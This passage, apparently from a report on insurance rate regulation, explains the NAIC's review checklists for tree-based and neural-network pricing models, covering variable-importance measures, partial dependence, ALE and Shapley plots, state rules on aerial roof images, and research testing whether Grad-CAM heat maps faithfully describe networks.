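*Variable importance* (B.3.f) is the closest thing to a p-value in the new list. It ranks variables by how much they contribute to the model. Kloese described three versions. *Gain* measures how much a variable's splits improve the predictions, *cover* counts the observations those splits affect, and *frequency* counts how often the trees use the variable. These versions can rank variables differently, so the insurer has to explain which one it used.

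A regulator can use the ranking to decide which variables to examine. The top variables have the largest effect on prices. Those at the bottom may not belong in the model, though a low-ranked variable can still help identify a small group of unusual risks.

Variable importance measures how much a model relies on a variable, and an overfitted model can rely heavily on noise. Good results for the model as a whole don't show that each variable is predictive, either. *Non-GLM Model Documentation* (Kloese, Yu and Perez, 2024) describes a test in which the data for a GLM included 100 columns of random numbers. Seven of the columns had p-values below 5 percent. When the two with the lowest p-values were added to the model, a chart of its predicted and actual losses still looked reasonable. An insurer could therefore present a reasonable-looking chart for a model that uses random numbers to set prices.

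A better check is to refit the model without the variable and see whether it makes larger errors on new data. Under the NAIC's revised 2025 checklist, this counts as evidence that a variable in a GLM is significant. The check would work equally well for a tree-based model, but the NAIC's checklist for trees has no corresponding requirement, so regulators would have to ask for it themselves.

### A plot and an explanation for every variable

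The requirement for a rational explanation rises in importance from level 3 for GLMs to level 1 for tree-based models, and the insurer must also supply at least one plot for each variable showing how the model's prediction changes with it (B.3.d).

The NAIC gives no reason for the change, but an obvious one is that tree-based models are harder to read. A reviewer looking at a GLM can see, without asking for an explanation, that recent movers pay 25 percent more. If the model has 1,000 trees, the reviewer needs a plot to tell whether recent movers pay more or less, and therefore to judge whether the effect makes sense.

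A plot can also test an explanation more strictly than a relativity can. Suppose an insurer says that losses are higher after a move because drivers don't yet know the roads. A GLM with a single factor for the first 12 months after a move can't show whether the extra losses fade as drivers learn the roads. The plot from a tree-based model that uses the number of months since the move can show this, and if the curve rose again in month nine, the insurer would have to explain why.

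However, as with a GLM, the insurer can write its explanation after seeing the result. A complicated curve gives the insurer more freedom to invent an explanation than a single relativity does.

The NAIC names three kinds of plot, and the insurer can choose among them. All three are *post-hoc explanations*, meaning that a separate calculation produces them from the finished model. They can show different results for the same model.

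#### Partial dependence

A *partial dependence plot* shows the average prediction when every customer has the same value of one variable. To find the point for age 20, the software changes every customer's age to 20, leaves everything else alone, and averages the predictions. It then does the same for 21, 22 and so on. For variable $j$ and value $v$,

$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\, x_{i,-j})$$

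where $f$ is the model, $n$ is the number of policies and $x_{i,-j}$ stands for all the other characteristics of policy $i$.

Some of these customers could not exist, which is a problem. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers. Forty are aged 20 and have held a license for 2 years, 10 are aged 50 and have held one for 2 years, and 50 are aged 50 and have held one for 30 years. We can compare two small models for this insurer.

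- Model 1 charges $600 to anyone licensed for less than 10 years and $300 to everyone else.
- Model 2 charges $600 to anyone under 35. It charges older drivers $600 if they have been licensed for less than 10 years and $300 if not.

Each of the 100 customers pays the same price under either model. Model 1's partial dependence plot for age is flat at $450, because half of the customers are inexperienced whatever age the software gives them. Model 2's plot shows $600 at age 20 and $450 at age 50. The $150 difference comes entirely from impossible customers the software creates, 20-year-olds who have been driving for 30 years.

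A regulator looking at the plot for Model 2 might conclude that the insurer surcharges young customers and ask for a rational explanation, even though no customer pays such a surcharge. The plot can also hide real effects because it shows averages. If a recent move raises the price by $60 in cities and lowers it by $60 in an equal number of rural cases, the plot will show no effect from moving.

The NAIC warns that partial dependence plots assume the variables are independent. Yet it leaves the table of correlations between variables at level 3 for tree-based models, reasoning that correlation is less of a problem for them than for GLMs. That is true of their predictions, but a reviewer needs the table to judge whether the plots are reliable. The 2025 checklist made the table essential for trees as well.

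#### Accumulated local effects

Kloese recommended *accumulated local effects* when variables are correlated. This method divides the range of a variable into narrow intervals and uses only the customers who fall within each one. To measure the effect of going from 24 to 26, for example, the software takes customers of about that age, calculates their predictions at 24 and at 26, and averages the differences. Adding up the average differences gives the curve:

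$$ALE_j(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in N_k} \big[ f(z_k,\, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1},\, x_{i,-j}) \big] - c$$

Here $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the ends of interval $k$, $N_k$ is the set of $n_k$ customers inside it, $k(v)$ is the interval that contains $v$, and the constant $c$ makes the average effect zero. If the prediction falls by $12 on average between 24 and 26 and by $8 between 26 and 28, the curve falls by $20 over the four years.

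Because the steps are small, the customers stay realistic. A 25-year-old who has been driving for seven years is still plausible at 24 or 26. But the method needs customers throughout the age range. The insurer in the example has nobody between 20 and 50, so the software would have to cross that gap in one step, and it would report the same false $150 difference for Model 2.

#### Shapley values

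*Shapley values* divide one customer's prediction among the variables, using a method from game theory. The value for a variable is the amount it adds to the prediction, averaged over every order in which the variables could enter:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[ v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) \big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $p$ variables, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $j$, and $v(S)$ is the model's prediction given only the variables in $S$.

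In an example with two features, A means the driver is under 25 and B means the driver recently moved. The price is $400 with neither feature, $500 with A alone, $440 with B alone and $600 with both.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | $100 | $100 |
| B first, then A | $160 | $40 |
| Average | $130 | $70 |

The model attributes $130 of the $200 above the base price to age and the other $70 to the move. A GLM with relativities of 1.25 and 1.10 would have charged $550. The tree-based model charges $50 more because it captures the especially high cost of insuring young recent movers.

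A customer could easily mistake a Shapley value for the amount they would save. The move has a Shapley value of $70, but if it dropped off the customer's record, the price would fall by $100, from $600 to $500. An insurer that sends customers Shapley values should therefore not present them as savings.

The phrase "when the model knows only" usually can't be taken literally, because a finished model normally needs a value for every variable. Software often fills in the missing values from other customers and averages the resulting predictions, which can again produce the impossible 20-year-old with 30 years of experience. With this method, the baseline is usually the average prediction rather than a filed base price.

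Insurers can also apply all three methods to neural networks, though how accurate the methods are there is a separate question. For tree-based models, a regulator who sees strong correlations between predictors would do well to ask for accumulated local effects, even if the insurer has submitted something else.

### Recomputing the premium

*Reproducibility* means that an outsider can work out the model's prediction for any customer from the filing. For a GLM, element B.2.e calls for every coefficient needed to calculate the result for "any real or hypothetical set of inputs". Both lists include a means of calculating a customer's rate (C.7.g), ideally a spreadsheet or similar calculator if the model is complex.

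A regulator can use a calculator to check a bill or to experiment, for instance by changing a driver's age from 24 to 25 to see whether the price jumps by an unreasonable amount. But the regulator may not have the inputs. An insurer can easily supply a customer's credit score, for example, but not necessarily all the credit records behind it.

For trees, element C.9.d requires complete documentation that would allow someone to audit the model's predictions in the future. The NAIC accepts any of three forms:

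- diagrams of all the trees
- a set of if-else statements that reproduces them
- a table of every possible combination of characteristics, with the prediction for each

The amount of paper grows quickly. A GLM with ten variables, each with five levels, needs a base price and 50 factors, which fit on a page or two. A model with 1,000 trees of depth four has up to

$$1000 \times 2^4 = 16{,}000$$

end values, plus as many as 15,000 splits. A table of every combination of the ten variables has

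$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

rows, or about 195,000 pages at 50 rows per page. An eleventh variable with five levels would multiply that by five.

The American Property Casualty Insurance Association objected to these options in a letter that the NAIC published in 2025. It accepted that insurers could show every tree, but doubted that documentation that long would add any insight. It also said the full table was no more feasible for trees than for GLMs. The association is right about the table for any model with more than a few variables. A GLM has just as many combinations, but nobody needs to list them because the result for any combination can be calculated by multiplying its factors.

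The objection to filing the trees is weaker, because the diagrams are meant to let someone recompute a price, even if nobody would learn much by reading 1,000 of them. Kloese and colleagues suggested spot checks, though they thought that checking every prediction for an insurer's whole customer base would still be "extremely difficult". In a spot check, the insurer lists a few sample customers with the result from each tree and the model's final prediction, and a reviewer can follow some of these through the diagrams by hand.

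Much of that difficulty comes from the format. Each customer passes through at most four splits in each of 1,000 trees, so a million customers require up to four billion simple comparisons, which a computer can do in minutes. Turning diagrams into code is the slow part, as Kloese pointed out in 2021. An insurer already has its model as a computer file, and a regulator with the right staff could run that file on test cases. The appendix doesn't specifically ask for that file, although if-else statements in a usable format would serve the same purpose.

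The 2025 checklist requires less at the start of a review. Its essential items include a diagram of the first tree in each model and worked calculations for 10 sample customers. The NAIC moved the complete documentation from level 1 to "sometimes needed" and kept it there in the October revision.

The first tree shows how splitting works but explains little of the price. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model applies only a tenth of that tree's correction, and hundreds of later trees supply the rest. Kloese and colleagues noted that individual trees in a boosted model can be counterintuitive because they are fitted to the errors of the trees before them.

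The missing documents would matter most in a later dispute. Suppose a customer complains in 2029 about a premium from 2026, and the insurer has since replaced its model. The checklist requires the insurer to keep the modeling data for at least seven years, but that data alone may not be enough to rebuild the old model. Random forests and many boosted models use random samples, so refitting one can produce different trees unless the insurer has also kept the settings, the software version and the random seed. A regulator who had obtained all the trees in 2026 could recompute the premium from them.

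## What regulators ask about neural networks in pricing

A neural network can be harder to understand than a model with 1,000 trees, even when it takes fewer pages to write down. Actuaries discussed this problem years before the NAIC had a list of questions for insurers that use neural networks.

### Could an insurer file one?

In March 2018, the Casualty Actuarial Society held a session on whether an insurer could file a neural network as its rating plan. In *Neural Networks*, Cooksey (2018), an actuary at the software company Guidewire, argued that it could, contrary to the conventional wisdom. Cooksey reasoned that a network is a formula with weights, like a GLM, so anyone who has the weights (42 for the network on the slides) can calculate a rate. In Cooksey's view, networks are harder to explain only because the individual weights have no simple meaning.

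Cooksey thought insurers could manage the practical problems. An insurer could measure how much a characteristic matters by giving every customer the average value, refitting the network and seeing how much accuracy it loses. To answer a complaint, the insurer could fit a GLM to the network's predictions and take the reasons from the GLM, although this loses some detail. Cooksey accepted that reversals, such as a price that falls with age, rises briefly at 52 and then falls again, are easier to control in a GLM.

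In *Neural Networks*, Hess (2018), who worked at the Ohio Department of Insurance, saw no reason why a neural network should be harder to file than anything else of equal complexity. Ohio law generally leaves the design of a rating plan to the insurer but lets the state demand the information that supports a filing, and Hess warned that staff would keep asking until they were satisfied. He added that this was only his opinion, that it applied only to Ohio, and that he hadn't seen the filing.

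### A network that anyone could recompute

Suppose a car insurer files a network that calculates expected losses from 40 characteristics. The first layer has 64 units, the second has 32 and the last has one, which produces the prediction. Each unit has a weight for every number it receives, plus a constant, so the total number of parameters is

$$(40 \times 64 + 64) + (64 \times 32 + 32) + (32 \times 1 + 1) = 4{,}737$$

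At 50 numbers per page, the neural network's parameters fill 95 pages. The boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth four needed up to 31,000 splits and end values. If the insurer files the network's parameters, its activation function, and the rules for turning each characteristic into a number, a regulator can recompute any customer's prediction exactly in a spreadsheet.

But the regulator could not tell from the 95 pages whether recent movers pay more. The recent-mover variable has 64 weights in the first layer, some positive and some negative, and their effects pass through 32 more units before they reach the price.

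Two insurers could file different tables of neural network weights and charge identical prices. Many networks use an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. In such a network, an insurer could double every weight feeding into a unit, double the unit's constant, and halve the weights on its output. A weight of 0.3 for recent movers would become 0.6, but every premium would stay the same. In a GLM, doubling the coefficient for young drivers from 0.223 to 0.446 would raise their surcharge from 25 percent to 56 percent.

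### The NAIC's checklist

The NAIC's Model Review Manual includes a Neural Network Checklist in Appendix C. A small group led by Tom Zuppan of Arizona prepared the revision that the task force adopted in November 2025. According to the NAIC's minutes, the revised checklists were attached with tracked changes. The NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Meeting Summary Report* (2026) for August and its summary for March list no later revision.

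The revision changed little in the neural network checklist. An analyst in Minnesota suggested that insurers report errors on holdout data as well as test data, and the NAIC added that option. It also now requests the credentials of only the lead modeler and the reviewing actuary, rather than the whole modeling team. It added an item on how the insurer will explain the model's results to policyholders, which it listed as "sometimes needed".

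Many of the questions concern aerial photographs, because insurers use neural networks to assess houses from them. Carrier Management's *Using Aerial Imagery in Insurance and Related AI* (2026) describes software that turns these images into roof condition scores, hazard indicators and measures of the cleared space around a house. Insurers use the images to decide whom to cover and what to charge. The article cites no individual rate filings, so it doesn't show how many insurers have filed such a score as a pricing factor.

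In its letter to the NAIC, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association objected that the checklist seemed to treat neural networks and classification as the same thing, although networks can do other jobs and other models can classify. The objection is fair, because several of the essential items concern false positives. A network that sorts roofs into "good" and "poor" can produce a false positive, but one that predicts a dollar amount of claims, such as $312, can't.

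### Settings and overfitting

The insurer reports the learning rate, the number of *epochs* (passes through the training data), the *batch size* (how many records the software uses for each adjustment of the weights), the activation function, the number of layers and units, and how it chose the starting weights. It also explains how it limited overfitting and states whether it used any of three common methods. *Early stopping* ends the training when errors on held-back data stop falling. *Regularization* penalizes large weights. *Dropout* switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend too much on any of them.

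A reviewer can calculate how many parameters a network has from the numbers of layers and units. A network with 4,737 parameters would be small for an insurer with two million policies. An insurer with 10,000 policies would have only about two policies per parameter, so overfitting would be a serious risk.

Reviewers have less guidance for judging answers about neural networks than for judging answers about trees. The NAIC's 2022 appendix on tree-based models gives benchmarks, such as that a tree depth of eight is extremely high. The manual includes that appendix and two others on extensions of the GLM, but none on neural networks, so a reviewer who learns that the batch size was 256 has no official guidance on whether that is a concern.

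### Plots and heat maps

For networks that use ordinary data, such as age and mileage, the NAIC asks for Shapley plots for each variable and *waterfall plots* for individual records. A waterfall plot starts at the average prediction and adds the customer's Shapley value for each variable, one bar at a time, until it reaches the model's prediction for that customer.

For convolutional networks, which detect small visual patterns across an image, the insurer supplies Grad-CAM images. These are heat maps laid over the photograph to show which areas contributed most to the network's score.

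In both cases, the insurer provides the 10 worst scores, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, with comments on what drove each result. If the heat map for a misjudged sound roof highlights a tree's shadow, the reviewer has found a likely cause of the error and can ask how often shadows fall on roofs in the insurer's photographs. This assumes the heat map describes the network correctly, which researchers have questioned.

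The choice of examples also limits what a reviewer can learn. The houses with the 10 worst scores will probably have obvious damage. The difficult cases are near the cutoff between good and poor, and the checklist doesn't require any of them. An insurer with 400 false positives can choose which 10 to submit. A regulator would learn more by asking for a random sample of the errors and some houses close to the cutoff.

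### Who decides that a roof is poor

A network learns to recognize poor roofs from photographs that people have labeled. The NAIC asks who labeled them, how they decided, how many people labeled each image and how often they agreed.

A high rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two people each label the same 1,000 roofs and each marks 100 of them as poor. They agree on 900 roofs, which sounds good. But if they had picked their 100 roofs at random, they would still have agreed about 82 percent of the time, because both would have called most roofs good:

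$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

The 100 disagreements also mean that the two labelers agreed that a roof was poor in only 50 cases. When one called a roof poor, the other agreed just half the time. A regulator should therefore ask how often the labelers agreed on the poor roofs, as well as overall.

The insurer then tests the finished network and reports the results in a *confusion matrix*, which compares the predicted classes with the actual ones. Here is an example for 1,000 roofs, 100 of them poor.

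| | Actually poor | Actually good |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted poor | 80 | 40 |
| Predicted good | 20 | 860 |

The NAIC asks for three figures that come from this table. *Accuracy* is the share of all predictions that are right, here 94 percent. A network that called every roof good would score 90 percent, so accuracy is not very informative when poor roofs are rare. *Recall* is the share of poor roofs that the network finds, here 80 percent. *Precision* is the share of roofs marked as poor that are poor, here only 67 percent. If the insurer adds a surcharge for poor roofs, one in three of the households paying it has a good roof.

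Precision also varies by state, because it depends on the share of roofs that are poor. In a state where only 2 percent of roofs are poor, a network with the same error rates would mark about 60 of every 1,000 roofs as poor, and only 16 of those would actually be poor. The NAIC asks how many images come from each state, but it doesn't ask for a separate confusion matrix for the state reviewing the filing, which would be well worth requesting.

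All of these figures depend on how roofs were judged to be "actually poor." If the labelers used the same photographs as the network, and both mistake dark stains for damage, the error will count as a correct prediction. Someone examining the roof in person could catch it. The NAIC asks whether the insurer compared the network's predictions with an independent report, such as a roof inspection, but an insurer can answer that it did not.

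### What the other checklists include

| Item | GLMs | Tree-based models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational explanation of each variable | Essential | Essential | Not listed |
| Data dictionary | Essential | Essential | Not listed |
| The full model (coefficients, trees or weights) | Essential | Sometimes needed | Not listed |
| Chart of predicted and actual losses on new data | Essential | Essential | Not listed |
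| Effect on customers' premiums | Essential | Essential | Not listed |
| Confusion matrix | Not listed | Not listed | Essential |
| How customers can appeal | Not listed | Not listed | Essential |

Most of the gaps make sense if the network supplies a roof score to a GLM. The insurer then answers the GLM checklist as well, giving a rational explanation for the score (poor roofs leak and lose shingles in storms), showing that the score predicts losses, and calculating how premiums will change. A data dictionary for a photograph would be pointless, since a color image of 500 by 500 pixels consists of 750,000 numbers, none of which means anything alone.

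The gaps are harder to defend if a network calculates the whole price from 40 characteristics. An insurer using trees would have to explain why each of the 40 should affect losses and comment on whether each plotted effect is reasonable. With a network, it would submit Shapley plots and describe what drove the scores of some individual customers, but the checklist would not require it to justify any of the 40 effects. It would face fewer questions for choosing a model that is harder to read. A state can also send the insurer the questions for trees, and should do so when it receives such a filing.

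### A person with a checklist

The NAIC asks whether a person using "an objective criteria checklist" can reproduce the network's prediction, rather than requesting the weights. For roofs, the criteria might be missing shingles, a tarp, a sagging ridge, or debris covering more than a tenth of the surface.

If the network rates a roof poor and the homeowner finds none of the defects on a list like that, the homeowner has a specific reason to appeal, which 95 pages of weights would not provide. The list also helps a regulator judge what the score measures. If people who follow it usually reach the same answer as the network, the network is less likely to have learned something else, such as how expensive the neighborhood looks.

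However, a person with a list can't check a bill exactly. Suppose the insurer scores roofs from 0 to 100 and adds a surcharge below 72. A person might tell a good roof from a poor one, but not a 71 from a 73. If the person and the network disagree, the regulator can't tell whether the network made an ordinary mistake or the insurer used a different version from the one it filed. A regulator with the weights and the photograph could find out in seconds by running the network.

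The test also works only when the network does something people can do. Nobody can look at 40 characteristics of a driver and estimate next year's claims by following a short list. Even for photographs, a network might predict losses better than an inspector because it detects faint patterns that people miss, and the insurer would then have to answer "no". The NAIC sets no minimum rate of agreement and doesn't specify what should follow a "no".

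The two requirements serve different needs, and a regulator could reasonably ask for both. To settle later disputes, the insurer would also have to keep the photograph of each roof and the version of the network that scored it. This checklist's seven-year guarantee covers only the modeling data, which doesn't include photographs taken after the insurer built the model.

### Old photographs and the right to object

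A photograph of a roof can also be out of date, even if the network scores it correctly. The NAIC therefore asks for the season in which the images were taken, the insurer's standards for image quality, how often it refreshes the images, and a histogram of the age of each house's latest image. Insurers also have to describe how customers can appeal and whether they can request an updated score or submit a new photograph. These items require only a description, so an insurer with no appeal process can comply by saying so.

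State regulators have gone further, mostly in response to complaints about canceled or nonrenewed policies. Homeowners told the Maine Bureau of Insurance that some aerial images were more than 18 months old or showed the wrong building. They also said they could not dispute the findings without requesting a hearing or complaining to the bureau. In the Pennsylvania Insurance Department's *Shapiro Administration Urges Insurers to Properly Use Aerial Imagery and Verify Damages*, the commissioner said some images "barely identify the structure of the home".

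Several states have told insurers not to rely on images alone. Tennessee did so in April 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Another State, Tennessee, Warns Insurers About the Proper Use of Drone Images* (2026). PropertyCasualty360's *Connecticut Notice on Homeowners Nonrenewal Guidelines* (2024) quotes Connecticut's position that streaks and discoloration are not a legitimate reason to drop a customer, and that insurers need evidence of material damage that makes a loss more likely.

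Connecticut's rule applies a kind of rational explanation to what the photograph shows. Streaked roofs might have higher losses on average, perhaps because they are older, and a network trained on claims could learn to rate them as riskier. Under the notice, an insurer could not drop a customer because of the streaks, even if the correlation was real. Heat maps could help an insurer check whether its network responds to the streaks.

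Other states limit the age of the image. Under a Georgia law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, insurers that cancel or nonrenew a policy because of an aerial image must provide the date-stamped image or access to it, and the image must be less than 12 months old. They must also explain how to appeal and allow 60 days to fix the problem (Rabb, 2026, *Georgia's 'Strongest Insurance Bill' Kicks in Jan. 1 With Changes on Images*). Nearmap, a company that sells property images, lists limits of 12 months in Kentucky, 15 in Rhode Island and 24 in Louisiana, Indiana and Vermont in its tracker, *Insurance regulations by state*. The April version of a California bill set the limit at 180 days and gave customers the right to request an in-person inspection (California Assembly Committee on Insurance, 2026, *AB 1559*).

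An age limit doesn't guarantee that an image shows the roof's current condition. If an airplane photographs a roof in January and the owner replaces the roof in March, the image will still meet a 12-month limit at a November renewal. A Nearmap executive made a similar point about the Georgia law. An appeal process with updated photographs deals with this problem better than a shorter limit would, provided customers know about the score.

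Colorado already requires such notice for wildfire scores. Insurers must tell customers each year their score, the range it falls in, what affects it, how they might improve it and how to appeal, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Insurers Now Required to Give Annual Wildfire Risk and Mitigation Discount*. Insurers could give the same notice for roof scores.

Most of these rules cover decisions to drop a customer, so they may not apply to a surcharge based on the same photograph. Colorado's March 2026 guidance covers both. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *New Bulletin 5.57 Aerial Imagery* (2026) recommends images no more than 12 months old for underwriting and rating, and tells insurers to make sure the information they use reasonably supports decisions based on a model's output.

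The division has since proposed weakening the bulletin. The Consumer Federation of America's *Comments on Draft of Revised Bulletin No. B-5.57* (2026) objected in September that the draft removes the words "pricing" and "rating" and that the division gave no reason for the changes. The draft would also raise the age limit for photographs to 18 months, according to Nearmap. If Colorado adopts the draft, the bulletin will still advise insurers against dropping a customer because of a two-year-old photograph, but no longer against raising the customer's price because of it.

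## Whether explanation methods describe a neural network correctly

The NAIC's neural network checklist relies on Shapley plots for ordinary data and Grad-CAM heat maps for photographs. Both are post-hoc explanations, so they can describe the network incorrectly. Researchers have tested these methods for years, mostly outside insurance, and the results affect how much a regulator should trust the explanations.

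### Answering a regulator's questions about a pricing network

*Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing* (Kuo and Lupton, 2020) trains a neural network to price car insurance and then explains it as an insurer might to a regulator. The paper uses 1,707,651 records from the first half of 2012, published by Brazil's insurance regulator, and holds back a fifth of them for testing. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units each and predicts claims costs from six inputs: the driver's age range and sex, the car's category, make and age, and the region.

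They asked three questions that a regulator would be likely to ask.

| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which characteristics matter most? | Shuffle one characteristic among the customers and measure how much accuracy falls | The make of the car matters most and the driver's sex least |
| How does the prediction change with a characteristic? | Partial dependence plot | Predicted costs fall as the car ages, until about 18 years |
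| What drove one customer's prediction? | Fix the customer's characteristics one at a time and record each change in the average prediction | Being a man aged 18 to 25 raised it, and his seven-year-old, domestically built GM car lowered it |

Predicted costs rose again for cars older than 18 years. A histogram under the plot showed very few such cars, so a reader could discount the rise.

Kuo and Lupton defined a model as interpretable if its explanations can answer an agreed set of questions. They wanted actuaries to write the questions with regulators and representatives of the public, and to set standards for acceptable answers. Their case study shows that an insurer can use ordinary software to answer such questions about a neural network.

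The study doesn't show that the answers are right, because it never tested the charts against the network's behavior. It also skipped the usual tuning and validation, since its purpose only required a network that made predictions. It is therefore not evidence that a network would price better than a GLM. The network's six inputs are also much easier to explain than 40 would be.

### A convincing explanation can be false

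An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the model produces its output, and *plausible* if it convinces a reader. A reviewer who asks whether a chart makes sense is checking only plausibility.

Suppose a network rates a roof as poor. The heat map covers one slope, and the insurer comments that the network detected missing shingles there. The photograph does show missing shingles on that slope, so the reviewer accepts the explanation. But the slope also has dark streaks, which Connecticut does not accept as a reason to drop a customer.

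To find out whether the network relies more on the streaks or the missing shingles, the insurer could edit only the streaks out of 100 such photographs. If the network then rated 70 of the roofs as good, it had been relying mainly on the streaks, and the reviewer had approved a false explanation.

The reviewer's own knowledge makes this mistake more likely. Someone who knows that poor roofs lose shingles will find a map that highlights the shingles convincing, even if the network relies on something else. A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and reject a faithful map because it looks strange. If a network relies on the shadows of trees, a faithful map should highlight the shadows, and rejecting it would encourage insurers to switch to a method that produces tidier maps.

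### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the method that the NAIC's checklist names. The layers of a convolutional network produce grids of numbers called *feature maps*. Each map records how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image, so one map might respond to dark patches and another to straight edges. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer:

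$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the network's score for a class, such as "poor roof", $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and $Z$ is the number of positions. The software calculates the *gradient* at each position, which is how fast the score would change if that value changed slightly. It averages the gradients across the map to get the map's weight, $\alpha_k$. Then it multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero. The heat map $L$ is this grid, enlarged and laid over the photograph.

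Each step discards information. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells. If an aerial photograph shows an area 84 feet across, each cell covers a square six feet wide, so the grid is too coarse to pick out a single shingle.

Replacing negative totals with zero removes the evidence against the class. If new flashing around a chimney lowered the "poor" score, the heat map would leave the chimney blank, as if it had no effect on the score.

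The map also shows where the evidence is in the image, but not what the evidence is. In *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), researchers trained a network to identify trees from photographs of bark. When the network chose the wrong species, the maps for the wrong and right species highlighted the same patch of bark. A reviewer would have learned nothing from either map about the cause of the error. For the same reason, a regulator can't tell from a heat map whether a network responds to streaks or to missing shingles on the same slope.

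The averaging causes a more serious problem, because a pattern may affect the network's score in one place and not in another. Suppose a feature map has two positions, the roof and the driveway, with a dark patch of strength 5 at each. The gradient is 0.8 at the roof and 0 at the driveway, so only the patch on the roof affects the score. Grad-CAM applies the average gradient, 0.4, to both positions, so each gets a value of $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ and the driveway appears as bright as the roof.

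### Heat where the network had no access

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested whether this happens in a realistic network. They took a standard design for recognizing objects in photographs and permanently set some of its weights to zero, so that the bottom 24 percent of a picture could not affect the output. The network's top five guesses still included the correct answer 87.0 percent of the time, compared with 90.4 percent for an unrestricted version.

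They then made two sets of 100 pictures, with each picture showing one animal in the usable area and another of the same kind at the bottom. A faithful heat map should be blank at the bottom. They measured the magnitude of the map in that strip as a share of that of the whole map. A completely uniform map would score about 49 percent.

| Method | Composite photographs | AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
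| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Grad-CAM did better than a uniform map, so its maps contained some information about the network. But a reviewer would still have seen highlighting on an animal that could not have affected the result.

HiResCAM avoids the error because it multiplies each position by its own gradient instead of an average gradient. In the example of the dark patches, it would give the roof a value of 4 and the driveway 0. In this experiment, however, its maps were blank across the bottom 61 percent of the picture, even though only the bottom 24 percent was unavailable to the network. A regulator who switched to HiResCAM would see fewer false highlights but could miss areas that affect the score.

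### Scrambling the network

Another way to test a method is to randomize the network's weights and see whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, one layer at a time, starting at the output of a trained network. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that describes what it learned should change substantially.

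They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized the wrong labels, reaching more than 95 percent accuracy on the training data, but did no better than chance on new pictures. A faithful explanation of such a network should differ from one of a network trained on the correct labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with guided backpropagation to produce sharper maps, failed. Its maps barely changed as the researchers randomized the network's layers, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. With some other methods, the outline of a bird was still recognizable after several layers had become random. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake maps from a network trained on random labels for legitimate ones.

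Failing the test is a good reason to reject a method, but later work showed that passing it is only a weak reason to trust one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depended on the task, and that guided backpropagation passed when the task was changed. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), maps made of random noise scored well, because random noise looks different every time, whether or not the network has changed.

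In recent experiments, Grad-CAM also passed this test with qualifications. In *FedXCrop* (2026), researchers scrambled a network that detects crop diseases and compared the maps before and after for 40 images. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranking of the pixels had not changed. For Grad-CAM, the correlation fell to 0.39 when they scrambled the final classifier, and to between 0.15 and 0.18 when they also scrambled the middle and early layers. For another method, SmoothGrad, the correlation was still 0.81 after they scrambled the classifier and the last block of layers.

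Some newer methods related to Grad-CAM did much worse. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports that after the network could no longer classify anything, LayerCAM's maps still had a correlation of 0.92 with the originals, and Eigen-CAM's had a correlation of 1.00. An insurer that submitted Eigen-CAM maps would show the regulator the structure of the photograph. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which covers 565 images, also found Grad-CAM among the methods that responded most to scrambling in convolutional networks, but it cautions that this sensitivity does not make Grad-CAM faithful.

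### Hiding the highlighted pixels

A more direct test is to remove the pixels that the heat map ranks highest and see whether the network changes its answer. In a *deletion test*, the software blanks out pixels from hottest to coolest and records the network's confidence in its original answer along the way. The score is the average of these confidence values, so a lower score means a more faithful map. An *insertion test* starts from an empty picture and adds the hottest pixels first, so a higher score is better.

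*BarkNet-Lite* compared Grad-CAM's heat maps with a random control on 200 photographs of bark. Grad-CAM scored 0.298 for deletion, where lower is better, against 0.342 for the control. It scored 0.476 for insertion, where higher is better, against 0.354. The maps were better than chance, but the paper calls the difference modest. The deletion scores also had a spread of 0.154, more than three times the average advantage of 0.044, so a good average is weak evidence about any single map. A regulator receives about 30 maps under the NAIC's checklist.

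A map that looks more precise can be a less accurate guide to what a network uses. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on 200 photographs of hand signs. Grad-CAM++ highlighted compact areas around the fingers, while Grad-CAM highlighted the whole hand and some of the area beyond it. When the researchers kept only the highlighted area, the network's confidence fell by an average of 97 percent with the Grad-CAM++ maps and 54 percent with the Grad-CAM maps. The compact maps had left out much of what the network was using, though a reviewer judging by eye would probably have preferred them.

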